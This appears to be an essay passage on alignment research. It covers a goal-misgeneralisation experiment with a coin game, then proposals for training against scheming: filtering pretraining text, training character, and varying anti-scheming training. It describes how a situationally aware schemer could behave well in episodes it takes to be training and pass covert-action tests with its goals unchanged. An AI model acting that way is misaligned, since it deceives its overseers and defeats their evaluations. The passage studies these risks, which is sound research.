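A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. Going right and getting the coin both fitted this training, and the network learned to go right. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to make it learn to get the coin instead. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, so the network must have had a useful bias against them. But when the training fitted both obvious rules, its bias favoured going right, which nobody wanted.

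The extra episodes worked because going right fails in them. A schemer that understands its situation would succeed in any episode it took to be part of training, so adding such episodes wouldn't rule it out. Experimenters would have to change the odds between the candidates in some other way, for example by starting this round of training from different weights.

The researcher in the 2025 discussion proposed several such interventions, including filtering the pretraining text and training a model's character, because a model probably learns a behaviour more easily if its starting weights already favour it. However, the results of *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that harmful fine-tuning may undo the benefits of changing the pretraining text.

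Another participant suggested varying the anti-scheming training of Schoen and colleagues, who trained models on a narrow range of situations and tested them on a wider one. One variant would only penalise covert actions. Another would move the anti-scheming training to an earlier stage, before training by reward can encourage scheming. Each variant would change one component of the procedure. But the experiments would measure how often models act covertly in tests, and a model that recognised the tests could pass them with its goals unchanged.
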